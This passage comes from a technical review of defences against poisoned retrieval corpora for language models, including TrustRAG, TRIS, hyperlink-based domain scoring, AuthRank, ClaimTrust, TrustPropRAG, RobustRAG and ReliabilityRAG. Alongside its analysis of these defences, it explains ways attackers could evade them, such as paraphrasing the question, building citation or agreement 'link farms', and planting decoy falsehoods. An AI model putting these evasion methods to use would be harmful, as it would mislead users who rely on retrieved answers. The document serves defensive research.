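Clustering works if the attacker has planted several passages. For Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, with all five retrieved passages poisoned, clustering alone cut the attack's success rate from 98 to 6 percent. With two poisoned passages, the rate fell from 93 to 2 percent. With one, it fell only from 73 to 50 percent, because a lone passage has no near-copies to cluster with.

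Unlike RAGuard, this defence works almost as well when the poisoned passages don't contain a copy of the question. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released clustering code on five genuine and five poisoned passages per question, it removed 99.6 percent of the poisoned passages when they contained the question and 98 percent when they didn't. It also removed 12 percent of the genuine ones. In a more realistic run, the code received only the five top-ranked passages, which were all poisoned for 86 of 100 questions. The filter left the model with no passages for 84 questions, which blocks the false answer but provides no evidence for the true one.

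Attackers can also make their passages less alike. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that mixes false claims with harmless content and spreads the passages' vectors apart. TrustRAG could still reduce the attack's success, but only with a substantial loss of useful answers to questions that depend on retrieval.

Honest sources also resemble one another, which makes it harder to identify poisoned passages by their wording. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector that looks for words that recur across the retrieved passages and strongly influence the model's answer. At a balanced setting, it caught 88 percent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13 percent of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39 percent on 17 questions for which at least three genuine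 passages supported the right answer. That sample is small, but the problem is clear, because agreement among several sources is normally a reason to believe an answer.

Textual traces are useful against an attacker who copies a long question or plants several versions of one claim, but they give little protection against a single passage in ordinary prose. In their hardest test on NQ, Kumar and Sahaym took genuine passages, changed only the fact in question and matched the length to that of normal passages. Their detector missed 95 percent of these altered passages, compared with 12 percent of the PoisonedRAG passages without the copied question. The retriever still found 86 percent of the altered passages.

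### A model's own knowledge as a check

TrustRAG's second stage adds outside evidence. The language model first writes down what it knows about the question without consulting any documents. It then compares this with the retrieved passages, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and chooses the more reliable source for its answer. The whole process takes about twice as long as ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

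The second stage provides most of the protection against a single poisoned passage. Across three models and three collections, attacks with one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 24 to 54 percent of the time after clustering alone and 4 to 18 percent after both stages. But with all five passages poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 83 percent of NQ questions correctly. Those answers can only have come from its training, so the model hardly needed retrieval for the test questions.

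*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) filters 50 retrieved passages in three layers. The first encodes the passages again with a different encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second rejects a passage if its opening overlaps too much with the question. In the third, a language model answers the question from memory and then judges each passage separately. It rejects passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update, and keeps uncertain cases.

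The table gives the attack's success rate on NQ, in percent, for different combinations of layers. The attacker planted five passages per question.

| Layers in use | False passages that repeat the question | Machine-optimized passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | about 74 |
| 1 (clustering) | 33 | 57 |
| 2 (overlap with the question) | 4 | about 71 |
| 3 (model's own knowledge) | 68 | about 71 |
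| 1 and 2 | 3 | 53 |
| 1 and 3 | 11 | 28 |
| All three | 9 | 28 |

A simple comparison of words provides nearly all the defense against passages that repeat the question. It provides almost no defense against machine-optimized passages, and stopping those requires clustering and the model's knowledge together. Using all three layers works less well than using two against passages that repeat the question, because the third layer sometimes rejects genuine passages worded differently from the model's own answer.

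The defence also depends on how many passages are retrieved. With only five, clustering became unreliable and the attack succeeded 85 to 93 percent of the time. With ten or more, the success rate was 3 to 4 percent. A system that normally fetches five would have to fetch more to use this defence.

Bin Munir and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the system and paraphrases the question instead of repeating it. On NQ, an average of 4.97 of the five passages still reached the top 50, and the second layer removed almost none of them. The attack succeeded 32 percent of the time with the first two layers. Adding the third layer reduced this to 15 percent and raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 61 percent, compared with 76 percent without an attack. The third layer also added 16 to 19 seconds to each query, whereas running the first two layers and generating the answer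 takes about 0.35 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a medical or legal question but not for ordinary search.

Some of the results weaken the case for TRIS's design. Its first layer uses a different encoder from the retriever's, but replacing it with the retriever's own changed the attack success rate on NQ only from 32 to 33 percent, so the separate encoder probably wasn't responsible for the improvement. On 30 questions, the paraphrased attack succeeded 27 percent of the time against TRIS and 20 percent against TrustRAG, too small a difference to show which is better. The researchers have not yet tested an attacker who also knows which encoder the first layer uses.

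The third layer depends on facts the model already knows, but people often add retrieval to supply facts it doesn't. In a small test, Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training had ended. The third layer abstained on all ten and kept every passage that reached it, though the first two layers had removed all 30 planted passages. However, a paraphrased passage about a recent event would get past both the second and third layers. That would leave only clustering, which has little to detect when there is a single planted passage.

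## Hyperlinks between domains as a test for entry to a corpus

Links between domains on the open web provide evidence about a page that doesn't depend on its wording, and anyone can download them. The most literal way to apply TrustRank to a retrieval corpus is to score domains by their links and admit or refuse each document based on its domain's score. Researchers have tested most parts of this plan, but usually to find misinformation sites or choose training text, not to protect a retrieval system.

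### How Common Crawl maps and ranks domains

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages and publishes them for free. It builds each of its web graphs from three crawls. It first records which hosts link to which, then merges hosts that belong to the same registered domain, so news.example.com and shop.example.com both become example.com.

A link in this graph is a weaker endorsement than TrustRank assumes. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* explains that the graph includes every type of link, so a domain gains an inlink whenever another site loads an image, font or piece of code from it. The public graph also doesn't distinguish links labelled nofollow from other links.

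Much of the graph consists of domains that the crawler found through links but didn't fetch pages from. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the month's crawl fetched pages from 37.1 million registered domains, while the accompanying graph had 134.2 million. In the July graph, Common Crawl recorded no outgoing links for 63.2 percent of domains. Methods that judge a site by the sites it links to, such as Anti-TrustRank, can't score these domains.

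Common Crawl publishes two scores for each domain, PageRank and harmonic centrality. Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain is to the rest of the graph:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

The sum runs over every other domain u, and d(u, v) is the number of links on the shortest route from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no route to v adds nothing.

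Common Crawl considers this score harder to manipulate than PageRank, and a rough calculation supports that for link farms. Suppose 30 million domains can each reach a blog platform in three links. They would give the platform a score of 10 million, while a farm of 1,000 domains would add only 1,000 to its target's score.

Harmonic centrality is vulnerable to stolen links because it doesn't divide a domain's score among its outlinks. If 30 million domains can each reach a blog platform in three links, the platform scores 10 million. If the platform then links to a spam domain, the same 30 million domains can reach the spam domain in four links, which gives it a score of 7.5 million, three quarters of the platform's. Harmonic centrality also has no seed sites, so it measures prominence rather than trust.

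### Links as a filter for training text

In 2019 OpenAI used links to select the training text for its language model GPT-2. The collection, WebText, contained pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports about 45 million links, which yielded 8 million documents after cleaning. Users may vote for a link just because it is funny, so the rule selected pages that people liked, which were not always accurate.

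Common Crawl's rankings have a wider but less visible influence, because many developers train on the pages it collects. It uses harmonic centrality, alongside PageRank, to decide which addresses to fetch first. According to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), which Common Crawl cites, 64 percent of 47 language models used some filtered version of Common Crawl's data. The chance of getting into training data gives people a reason to manipulate harmonic centrality, and some search consultants now track it in the hope of getting their clients included.

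Centrality is a poor guide to quality. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compares ways of choosing which hosts to crawl when a crawler can fetch only 10 percent of the pages. Fetching the most central hosts first gathered 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order, depending on the text classifier used to judge quality. An ideal order would have gathered 4 to 8 times as many as the random order. Choosing hosts by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .org or .de) in the sample. Differences between languages accounted for part of the weak relationship between centrality and quality.

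Preferring central hosts may also remove specialized knowledge. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) gives every document the score of its host and builds training sets from either the most central or the most peripheral hosts. Its hypothesis is that central hosts provide broadly reusable text while peripheral ones hold specialized information. If so, a corpus built only from central hosts would be weakest on obscure questions, where people most need retrieval.

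### How often reliable sites link to unreliable ones

In *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers* (2021), Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues counted links from popular sites to misinformation sites, a form of the good-to-bad links that Gyöngyi and colleagues had not counted. They compared about 880 domains from lists of misinformation sources with about 880 popular sites that they had checked by hand. On the popular sites' home pages, 0.62 percent of outgoing links led to a listed misinformation site, compared with 17.9 percent on the misinformation sites' home pages. On pages one click deeper, the figures were 1.03 and 9.27 percent.

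Applying the earlier limit on leaked trust, B ≤ 5.7F, to these percentages gives a rough estimate. If every good domain sends 1.03 percent of its trust to bad domains, the bad domains together can hold at most 5.8 percent as much trust as the good ones. The real leak may be larger, because about 90 percent of the popular sites' links at that depth led to domains on neither list, and some of those are presumably unreliable. The rate also varied by subject, reaching 3.16 percent for entertainment sites.

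Waissbluth and Farid (2022), in *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation*, reduced each of 7,831 domains to three numbers: the share of its inlinks that came from known disinformation sites, the share of its outlinks that led to them, and the ratio of inlinks to outlinks. A simple classifier using only these numbers distinguished disinformation domains from good ones with 95.1 percent accuracy, compared with 95.7 percent for one that used the sites' text. However, the "good" class consisted of the web's most popular sites, so the classifier may partly have separated popular sites from obscure ones. That would be little help in judging an honest site that few people visit.

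Accuracy was lower on a set of only news sites, which is a harder test. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, reached 84 percent on 3,211 news domains, about two thirds of them reliable. They also found that more than half of the domains on older, unmaintained blocklists no longer worked. Owners of exposed sites can move to a new domain, as YourNewsWire did when it became NewsPunch in 2019.

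The same team came closest to running TrustRank on the modern web. In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), they gave starting credit only to reliable news sites in a Common Crawl graph of 93.9 million domains. On average, the PageRank of those sites rose to 646 times its former level, mostly because they were the seeds, but the PageRank of unreliable news sites also rose, to 4.7 times. Seeding from reliable news sites therefore lifted unreliable ones above many domains that had nothing to do with news.

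The team then tried removing links instead. They identified domains that linked to many unreliable news sites, used Anti-TrustRank to find more like them, and deleted all their outgoing links. Unreliable news sites lost 10 percent of their PageRank on average and reliable ones lost 2 percent. About 7,000 fairly prominent domains also lost at least half their PageRank. Of the 3,200 that a commercial database had categorized, 172 were law and government sites and 89 were universities, but only 14 were gambling sites. Carragher and colleagues suspect that link sellers also link to respectable sites as camouflage.

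### CrediBench

The largest test of domain scoring is *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026). It turns eight months of Common Crawl data into monthly graphs, each with more than 40 million domains and about 1 billion links, and adds text from the domains' pages. The experiments use data from October to December 2024. Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links, so the test leaves out many of the obscure sites that link-based methods handle worst.

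Kondrup and colleagues set two tasks. In the first, a model predicts a credibility score between 0 and 1 for each news site. The correct scores come from an existing collection of 11,520 domains, which combines the ratings of six expert sources, including professional fact-checkers. In the second, a model labels a domain as reliable or unreliable. For this task, they merged eight lists into a set of 662,575 labelled domains.

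They trained graph neural networks to use the links. Such a network represents each domain as a list of numbers and repeatedly combines that list with those of neighbouring domains, using weights it learns from labelled examples. TrustRank instead passes trust along links by a fixed rule. The graph neural networks worked best when they drew on domains up to three links away.

The table shows the best result for each type of input on the December graph. Average error is the typical distance between the predicted and expert scores, so lower is better.

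| Input | Average error | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every domain) | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Domain name, judged by a language model | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| Simple link statistics | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Links | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

Kondrup and colleagues summarize the improvement as a fall in average error from 0.162 to 0.107 and a rise in accuracy from 56 to 85 percent, but both baselines are weak. The 0.162 is GPT-5 mini's error when it saw only the domain's name, which is barely better than giving every site the average score. Simple link statistics had already reduced the error to 0.145. The 56 percent accuracy also comes from those statistics, and is only three points higher than always giving the same answer.

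Still, combining links with text raises classification accuracy by more than ten points over either input alone, so each must contain information that the other lacks. Some credibility scores predicted from links alone were also very inaccurate, with errors as large as 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The links-only model trained on October's graph was right 73.0 percent of the time in October but only 47.5 percent in November. A model that used both links and text barely changed, going from 81.4 to 81.2 percent. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the drop to turnover in the graph, since only 19 percent of links appeared in all three months. Another possible reason is that the links-only model partly memorized the random numbers it starts with for each domain. Whatever the cause, an operator who relied on links alone would have to retrain the model every month.

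### What the 85 percent measures

About 650,000 of the classification labels come from phishing lists, which contain fake login pages and similar traps. Roughly half of these labels mark legitimate sites, included for comparison. Another 31,540 labels come from a malware list. The misinformation lists contribute only 4,818, and a crowd-sourced list of Wikipedia editors' judgements contributes 3,935. A classifier could therefore do well overall while being wrong about most misinformation sites.

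Kondrup and colleagues also trained models on one type of label and tested them on the whole mixture.

| Training labels | Accuracy on all types |
|---|---|
| All types | 77.4% |
| Phishing lists | 76.4% |
| Wikipedia editors' judgements | 66.0% |
| Misinformation lists | 47.1% |

Most of the test domains came from phishing lists, so the good result from training on phishing is weak evidence of transfer. The result from training on misinformation is more informative. Accuracy was 47.1 percent and the F1 score, another measure of classification quality, was 32.0. A model gets exactly these figures if it gives every domain the same label and that label is wrong for 52.9 percent of them. Training on misinformation sites apparently did not help the model recognize phishing. The experiment did not include the reverse test, training on phishing and testing only on misinformation, which would matter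 more for a retrieval corpus.

Transfer in that direction will probably be poor as well, because a misinformation site can be old, well connected and technically harmless. In *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a public list of 2,672 domains with credibility problems, Google's Safe Browsing service flagged only two for malware or deception. The median domain was 14 years old, whereas phishers tend to use newly registered domains.

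*CRED-1* also illustrates two limits of domain ratings. Half of its domains are in a "mixed" category, for sites that publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading material, so no single verdict fits all their pages. Nearly all the domains it lists have known problems, so Loth and colleagues warn users to treat an unlisted domain as unknown, not reliable.

### When most domains are good

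The classification labels in CrediBench are split almost evenly between reliable and unreliable domains, but bad domains may be much rarer among the candidates for a corpus. If they are, most of a screen's warnings could be false even if it were right 85 percent of the time about every type of bad domain.

Suppose an operator screens 1,000,000 domains, of which 1 percent are bad, and the screen correctly classifies 85 percent of the good domains and 85 percent of the bad ones.

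| | Flagged | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad domains | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Good domains | 148,500 | 841,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 843,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,500 of the 157,000 flags, or about 5 percent, are correct. If the operator refuses every flagged domain, the share of bad domains in the corpus falls from 1 percent to 0.18 percent, but the corpus also loses 15 percent of the good domains. The 1,500 bad domains that remain are more than enough for a targeted attack.

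The result depends heavily on how common bad domains are. If 0.1 percent of domains were bad instead of 1 percent, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. The lower rate may be closer to that of the open web, since the classifier that Carragher and colleagues built for news sites flagged 0.1 percent of a random sample of Common Crawl domains as unreliable.

They improved the classifier's results by narrowing the search first. They found 270 domains that linked heavily to at least three known misinformation sites, then collected the other sites those domains linked to. Filtering for news, reliability and political extremity left about 2,000 candidates. Two researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found that 47 percent frequently published misinformation. Most of the errors were not news sites. Of the news sites in the sample, 83 percent were unreliable.

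A link-based score is most promising as a way to decide which domains a person should check first. In the example above, a reviewer with time for 1,000 domains would find about 10 bad ones in a random sample and about 54 among the flagged ones. An operator could find the most harmful domains sooner by starting with flagged domains whose passages the system retrieves often. If a flagged domain turns out to be good, the reviewer loses a few minutes and the domain stays in the corpus.

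Automatic refusal makes sense only where coverage matters little. A service that answers common health questions might need only a few hundred domains, so it can set a very high cutoff and ignore the many good sites below it. TrustRank also worked best at the top of its ranking. A service for historians or repair technicians would miss too much this way, because the only page that answers a question may be on a site with two inlinks. Even a high cutoff does not protect against a false page on a domain that passes. The test can't be used on a company's internal files, which have no public links between domains to score.

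## Trust scores from citations and agreement between documents

Documents in a corpus without hyperlinks can still be connected by citations, a shared publisher, or agreement on a figure. Researchers have built graphs from such relations and run versions of PageRank on them. These graphs can score single documents rather than whole domains, and they work on private files. But they make it harder to defend the second premise of the argument for trust propagation, that an attacker cannot easily forge the connections. A respected site's owner normally has to decide to link to a page, whereas anyone who can read a document can write another that agrees with it.

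### AuthRank: citations inferred by a language model

In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) try to protect systems that process cyber threat intelligence, such as reports about hacking groups and malicious domains. The content of these reports is hard to check because the information is often new to everyone, and an attacker can copy the format and vocabulary of a genuine report. Jia and colleagues therefore score each document by its position in a citation graph.

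Real citations are a poor basis for the graph because threat reports seldom contain them and a document may cite another to refute it. Jia and colleagues therefore use a language model to infer citations. For each pair of documents with a cosine similarity above 0.5, the model lists the factual claims in both and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly the second continues the first. If the second document is newer and continues the first, the graph gets an edge from the second to the first, with that number as its weight, but an older document can never cite a newer one.

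A weighted version of PageRank then gives each document an authority score:

a(p) = (1 − β)/n + β · Σ a(q) · w(q,p)/W(q)

Here n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and the sum runs over the documents q that cite p. The weight of q's citation of p is w(q,p), and W(q) is the total weight of all of q's citations. If a document cites two reports, with weights 0.9 and 0.3, three quarters of the authority it passes on goes to the first.

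Jia and colleagues adjust each document's score for its age and its authors' earlier work. A document loses 1 percent of its score for each month past a chosen relevance period, so one that is 24 months past it keeps 76 percent. Each document also receives the average score of its authors' earlier work, so that a new report by an established analyst doesn't start at zero. They then rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.

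For each question, the system retrieves the 2k most similar passages, reorders them by AuthRank and keeps the first k. Selecting by similarity first prevents a prestigious but irrelevant document from displacing a useful one. The language model also receives the scores, with an instruction to prefer high-scoring documents.

On MS MARCO, with one to five poisoned passages per question, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 percent in most cases. This collection has no dates or authors, so Jia and colleagues left out both adjustments. They don't explain how they decided the direction of a citation without dates.

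For threat intelligence, they collected about 300 excerpts from security companies, news agencies and Wikipedia. They asked five questions about known hacking groups and planted ten poisoned passages for each. The system answered four of the five correctly. For instance, the passages linking the group Cozy Bear to China scored at most 0.31, while a Wikipedia article linking it to Russia scored 0.92.

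The remaining question was about the purpose of a group called Scattered Spider. Every passage the system retrieved was poisoned, so reordering them could not help. But the model was also shown the scores, none of which was above 0.22. This gave it a reason to abstain, and it declined to answer.

In another test, a single fake blog post described a domain as harmless, although the attacker planned to use it for malware. The model repeated the claim without AuthRank, but answered that it didn't know when AuthRank was used. A genuine first report about the domain would also have had a low score, because nothing in the corpus would have cited it yet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which is serious in a field where the first warning matters most. They describe their five cases as illustrative and did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses true new reports.

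### How agreeing passages could act as a link farm

AuthRank has no seed set or other authority to vouch for documents. Every document automatically receives the constant (1 − β)/n, as in plain PageRank. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the system uses authority scores, but research on fake identities suggests that an attacker who does know could do much better. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic assumptions.

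Suppose an attacker plants n passages that make the same claim, one after another, and words each so that it reads as a continuation of all the earlier ones. Assume equal weights and no links to or from the rest of the corpus, and write c for the free constant. The newest passage scores c. Each older one collects a share from every newer one, and the oldest scores

c · (1 + β)(1 + β/2)(1 + β/3) … (1 + β/(n − 1))

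With β at 0.85, this comes to 4.1c for five passages, 7.4c for ten and 53c for a hundred. The average document scores at most 6.7c, as in the earlier link farm example. Ten planted passages are therefore enough to lift one of them above the average, and a hundred lift it to at least 7.9 times the average. The rule about dates helps by preventing the two-way exchange that multiplies a web spammer's score by 3.6, but an attacker can get around the rest of its effect by publishing the passages in the right order.

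Inferred citations also let an attacker collect endorsements from honest authors who have never seen the planted passage. If a passage contains nine true facts and one false one, the model may treat later genuine reports as continuations of it and add links from them to the passage. Jia and colleagues noticed incorrect connections between clean and malicious documents in their graphs, largely because the malicious ones also contained correct facts. On the web, a spammer has to hack a site, or pay or trick its owner, to get such a link.

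In the threat-intelligence test, the ten poisoned passages per question gained little from one another, and the highest score among them was 0.33. These passages were designed to be retrieved, so the test doesn't show how much passages designed to cite each other would gain. Jia and colleagues list "authority farming" and false author names among the attacks they have not tested. One remedy they suggest is to start authority from a small set of verified authors, which would make AuthRank a form of TrustRank.

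Older truth-discovery algorithms have the same weakness. They compare sources that disagree about a fact and estimate the reliability of the sources and the truth of the claims together. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) examines four of these algorithms and finds that the total weight behind a false value always grows as more fake sources assert it. In one of them, TruthFinder, the fake sources also raise one another's trust scores by agreeing.

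### Support and contradiction in ClaimTrust

In *ClaimTrust*, Qian, Li and Wang (2025) use both agreement and contradiction between documents, and start from a set of trusted documents. They had a language model extract 2,173 claims from 814 political news articles in a public collection of real and fake news. They then compared the 4,036 most similar pairs of claims and found 965 cases of support or contradiction, each of which became a positive or negative edge between two articles.

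An article starts with a score s₀ of 0.5, or 1 if it is trusted. The algorithm then repeats the update

s = 0.15 · s₀ + 0.85 · (P − N + 1)/2

where P is the average score of the articles that support it and N the average score of those that contradict it. Either is zero if there are no such articles.

Because P is an average, one supporter counts as much as a hundred with the same score, which makes link farms easier to build. Two fake articles that support each other and have no other connections each satisfy s = 0.075 + 0.425(s + 1), which gives a score of 0.87. A trusted article with no connections scores only 0.575. In the sample output that Qian and colleagues print, four articles have exactly the score of such a closed group, 0.8696.

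Fake articles can also lower a trusted article's score by contradicting it. If the same two fake articles both contradict a trusted article that no other article supports, the scores settle at 0.65 for the fakes and 0.30 for the trusted article. Jia and colleagues rejected negative edges because an attacker could use them to lower the scores of legitimate documents. They also found that a false claim could gain high authority in ClaimTrust if it was mixed with many true ones.

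The experiment gives little support for the method even without an attacker. The expected answer appeared in responses to three of the 200 test questions (1.5 percent), both with and without the trust scores. A language model also graded the responses from 0 to 1, and the average grade rose from 0.365 to 0.406 with the trust scores. Qian and colleagues give no figure for how well the scores separate the real articles from the fake ones.

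### TrustPropRAG: adding people's verdicts

Agreement can show which documents belong together, but not which group is right. TrustPropRAG, which appeared in September 2026, uses people's judgments to decide. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose collecting these judgments from users, who mark an answer as good or bad. Software then traces the answer back to the documents behind it and labels them reliable or unreliable.

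The graph joins two documents with a supporting edge if they agree or come from the same source, and with a contradicting edge if they conflict. A natural-language-inference (NLI) model finds the agreements and conflicts by classifying pairs of texts as supporting, contradicting or neutral. Each edge has a weight w between 0 and 1, which is the model's confidence for edges based on its classifications.

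Every document i gets a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. The system looks for the scores that make the sum of two losses as small as possible. The pairwise loss is

L_pair = Σ w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting pairs + Σ w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over contradicting pairs

A supporting pair adds nothing to the loss if its two scores are equal, and a contradicting pair adds nothing if they sum to 1. The feedback loss is

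L_fb = Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over labelled documents

where yᵢ is 0.9 for a document that users found reliable and 0.1 for one they found unreliable. Suppose that users confirm document A, that B supports A, and that C contradicts B. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 bring both losses to zero, so one label has determined three scores.

The contradiction term penalizes two low scores as well as two high ones. Once users have reported a false document, the term therefore pushes the score of anything that contradicts it towards 0.9, which can include other false documents. In the earlier example of the basketball court, whose area is 4,700 square feet, a passage that gives 5,000 conflicts with one that gives 5,200. An attacker could plant an obvious falsehood for users to report in order to raise the score of a subtler one that contradicts it. Li and Chen did not test such an attack.

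Labels have less influence on distant documents. Li and Chen prove that if the label values change, the score of document i changes by at most

|Δτᵢ| ≤ Σ γₖ · q^d(i,k), with q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

The sum runs over the labelled documents k. The distance d(i,k) is the number of edges on the shortest route from i to k, and γₖ is proportional to the change in k's label. κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the combined loss. If κ is 9, q is 0.5 and the limit halves with every step. If κ is 100, q is about 0.82 and labels can affect documents much further away. This resembles dampening in TrustRank.

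This result assumes that every connected part of the graph contains a labelled document. In a part without one, the final scores depend on the starting scores, which run from 0.3 to 0.7 and are highest for documents with the most support. A group of planted passages that support one another and have no other connections would keep the average of its starting scores, which could be close to 0.7. A genuine document with no connections would start lower. A link farm can therefore still gain an advantage in TrustPropRAG until someone labels one of its members.

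For each question, the system ranks documents by

r = ατ + (1 − α)s

where s is the similarity to the question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is 0.6. A false passage that matches the question perfectly but has a trust score of 0.1 gets 0.46. A document with a trust score of 0.9 gets 0.54 even if its similarity is zero, which is the problem Jia and colleagues avoided by selecting on similarity first. In Li and Chen's tests, answers were about equally good for any α between 0.5 and 0.8 and slightly worse above that range.

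TrustPropRAG was tested on three purpose-built corpora of 805 to 1,037 documents, each covering 300 questions, with fluent false documents added for half of the questions. With labels on 30 percent of all documents, between 77 and 96 percent of the top five documents were factual, depending on the corpus and retriever. For the baselines, the figure was 38 to 57 percent, but this reflects only ordinary retrieval, because defences such as TrustRAG remove passages after the retriever has chosen its five. The share of correct answers is a fairer comparison, and TrustPropRAG beat the best baseline there by 3 to 11 percentage points.

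The table shows how much each part of the system contributed, averaged over two of the corpora.

| Version | Factual documents in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 51% | 31% |
| Labels without propagation | 62% | 36% |
| Propagation along agreement and contradiction only | 79% | 44% |
| Full system, with source groups | 92% | 49% |

Propagation contributed more than the labels alone. If this held in a real corpus, a few labels could protect many documents, which was the aim of TrustRank. How far it would hold depends on the experiment's assumptions about sources and labels.

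### Simulated sources and plentiful labels

The last 13 points in the table come from source groups that Li and Chen invented because MS MARCO and NQ don't record sources in a usable form. They divided the factual documents into one set of groups and the false documents into another. This builds a stricter form of TrustRank's approximate isolation into the graph, because an edge between two documents in the same group can never carry trust from a true document to a false one. With 30 percent of documents labelled, a group of ten has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one label, which then affects the whole group.

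When a real attacker edits Wikipedia or breaks into a company's files, the false documents share a source with thousands of true ones. The third corpus, from TriviaQA, does have real web addresses, but its false documents were synthetic, and Li and Chen don't explain which addresses, if any, they assigned to those documents.

The 79 percent achieved without source groups is therefore the more informative result. It relies on edges from the NLI model. Li and Chen checked these edges against the known truth and found that, on MS MARCO, 29 percent of the supporting edges joined a factual document to a false one. Pairing documents at random would produce such mismatches at most about half the time. For comparison, Sehgal and colleagues found that about 1 percent of links on popular websites led to listed misinformation sites.

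Agreement, at least as this model detects it, therefore separates good documents from bad ones poorly. If factual documents passed even a fifth of their trust to false ones through agreement edges, the earlier limit on leaked trust would allow the false documents to hold more trust than the factual ones. TrustPropRAG still works because it also uses contradiction edges and because so many of its labels mark documents as false. Almost a third of the documents are labelled, so trust doesn't need to travel far.

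Reviewers in TrustRank's main experiment examined 0.004 percent of the sites, while Li and Chen used labels for 30 percent of the documents. Their smallest corpus, with 805 documents, needed only about 240 labels, which one person could provide in a few days, but 30 percent of the full NQ collection would be about 800,000 passages. The labels were also a random sample of true and false documents, as if users had already caught 30 percent of the attacker's passages. But when a document is first considered for a corpus, no user has yet seen an answer based on it.

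Li and Chen tested fewer and less accurate labels on MS MARCO. Labelling 10 percent of documents produced most of the improvement. Even when 40 percent of the labels were wrong, the system gave more correct answers than with no labels, at every share of labelled documents they tried. Both results are encouraging, but these tests appear to have kept the simulated source groups, which let correct labels outweigh wrong ones within a group. The wrong labels were also random, whereas an attacker who can submit feedback would target the few documents that matter for one question.

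A separate test used 100 questions from QACC, a collection in which real web pages, none of them planted, disagree with one another. TrustPropRAG answered 59 correctly, only three more than the best baseline, while ordinary retrieval answered 48. TrustPropRAG again had labels for 30 percent of the documents.

Comparing every pair of documents also becomes impractical as a corpus grows. It took about 18 minutes on one graphics card for the largest corpus, of 1,037 documents. At the same speed, it would take more than 200 years for NQ's 2.7 million passages. A builder would have to compare only similar passages, as AuthRank and ClaimTrust do, and might miss some connections.

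### Comparing only the retrieved passages

Waiting for a question and comparing only the five or ten passages retrieved for it takes much less computation. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG work this way, and both have mathematical guarantees. They need no labels and no graph of the whole corpus, but they rely on an assumed limit on how many of the retrieved passages are bad.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the language model answer the question from each passage separately, so one poisoned passage can corrupt only one answer. For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG then takes a vote among the answers. For free text, it counts the keywords in the answers and has the model write a final answer from the frequent ones. If the winning option from nine genuine passages leads by more than one vote, a single poisoned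 passage cannot change the result, whatever it contains.

Xiang and colleagues can prove, for a particular question, that the answer stays correct against any attacker who can poison a given number of passages. With one poisoned passage among ten, they could prove this for 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions but only 26 to 38 percent of short-answer ones. In the 38 percent case, the system answered 71 percent of questions correctly without an attack. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case and succeeded at most 15 percent of the time.

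The guarantee requires that useful genuine passages outnumber the poisoned ones, and it falls to zero when five of ten passages are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues think a system that has only the passages cannot avoid this limit, since a human reader would have the same difficulty. They recommend adding a defence at the retrieval stage to reduce the number of bad passages.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins by generating a separate answer from each passage. An NLI model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those passages to the language model. If several sets tie for largest, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. With ten passages, this search takes milliseconds.

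If the NLI model never errs and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the largest consistent set is exactly the genuine ones. The genuine passages all agree, and any consistent set with a poisoned passage must leave out every genuine one, so it is smaller. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect model. If at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and the error rates stay below certain limits, the probability that a poisoned passage gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. The proof treats errors on different pairs as independent, which is doubtful under attack because wording that makes the model miss a contradiction in one pair will probably do so in others.

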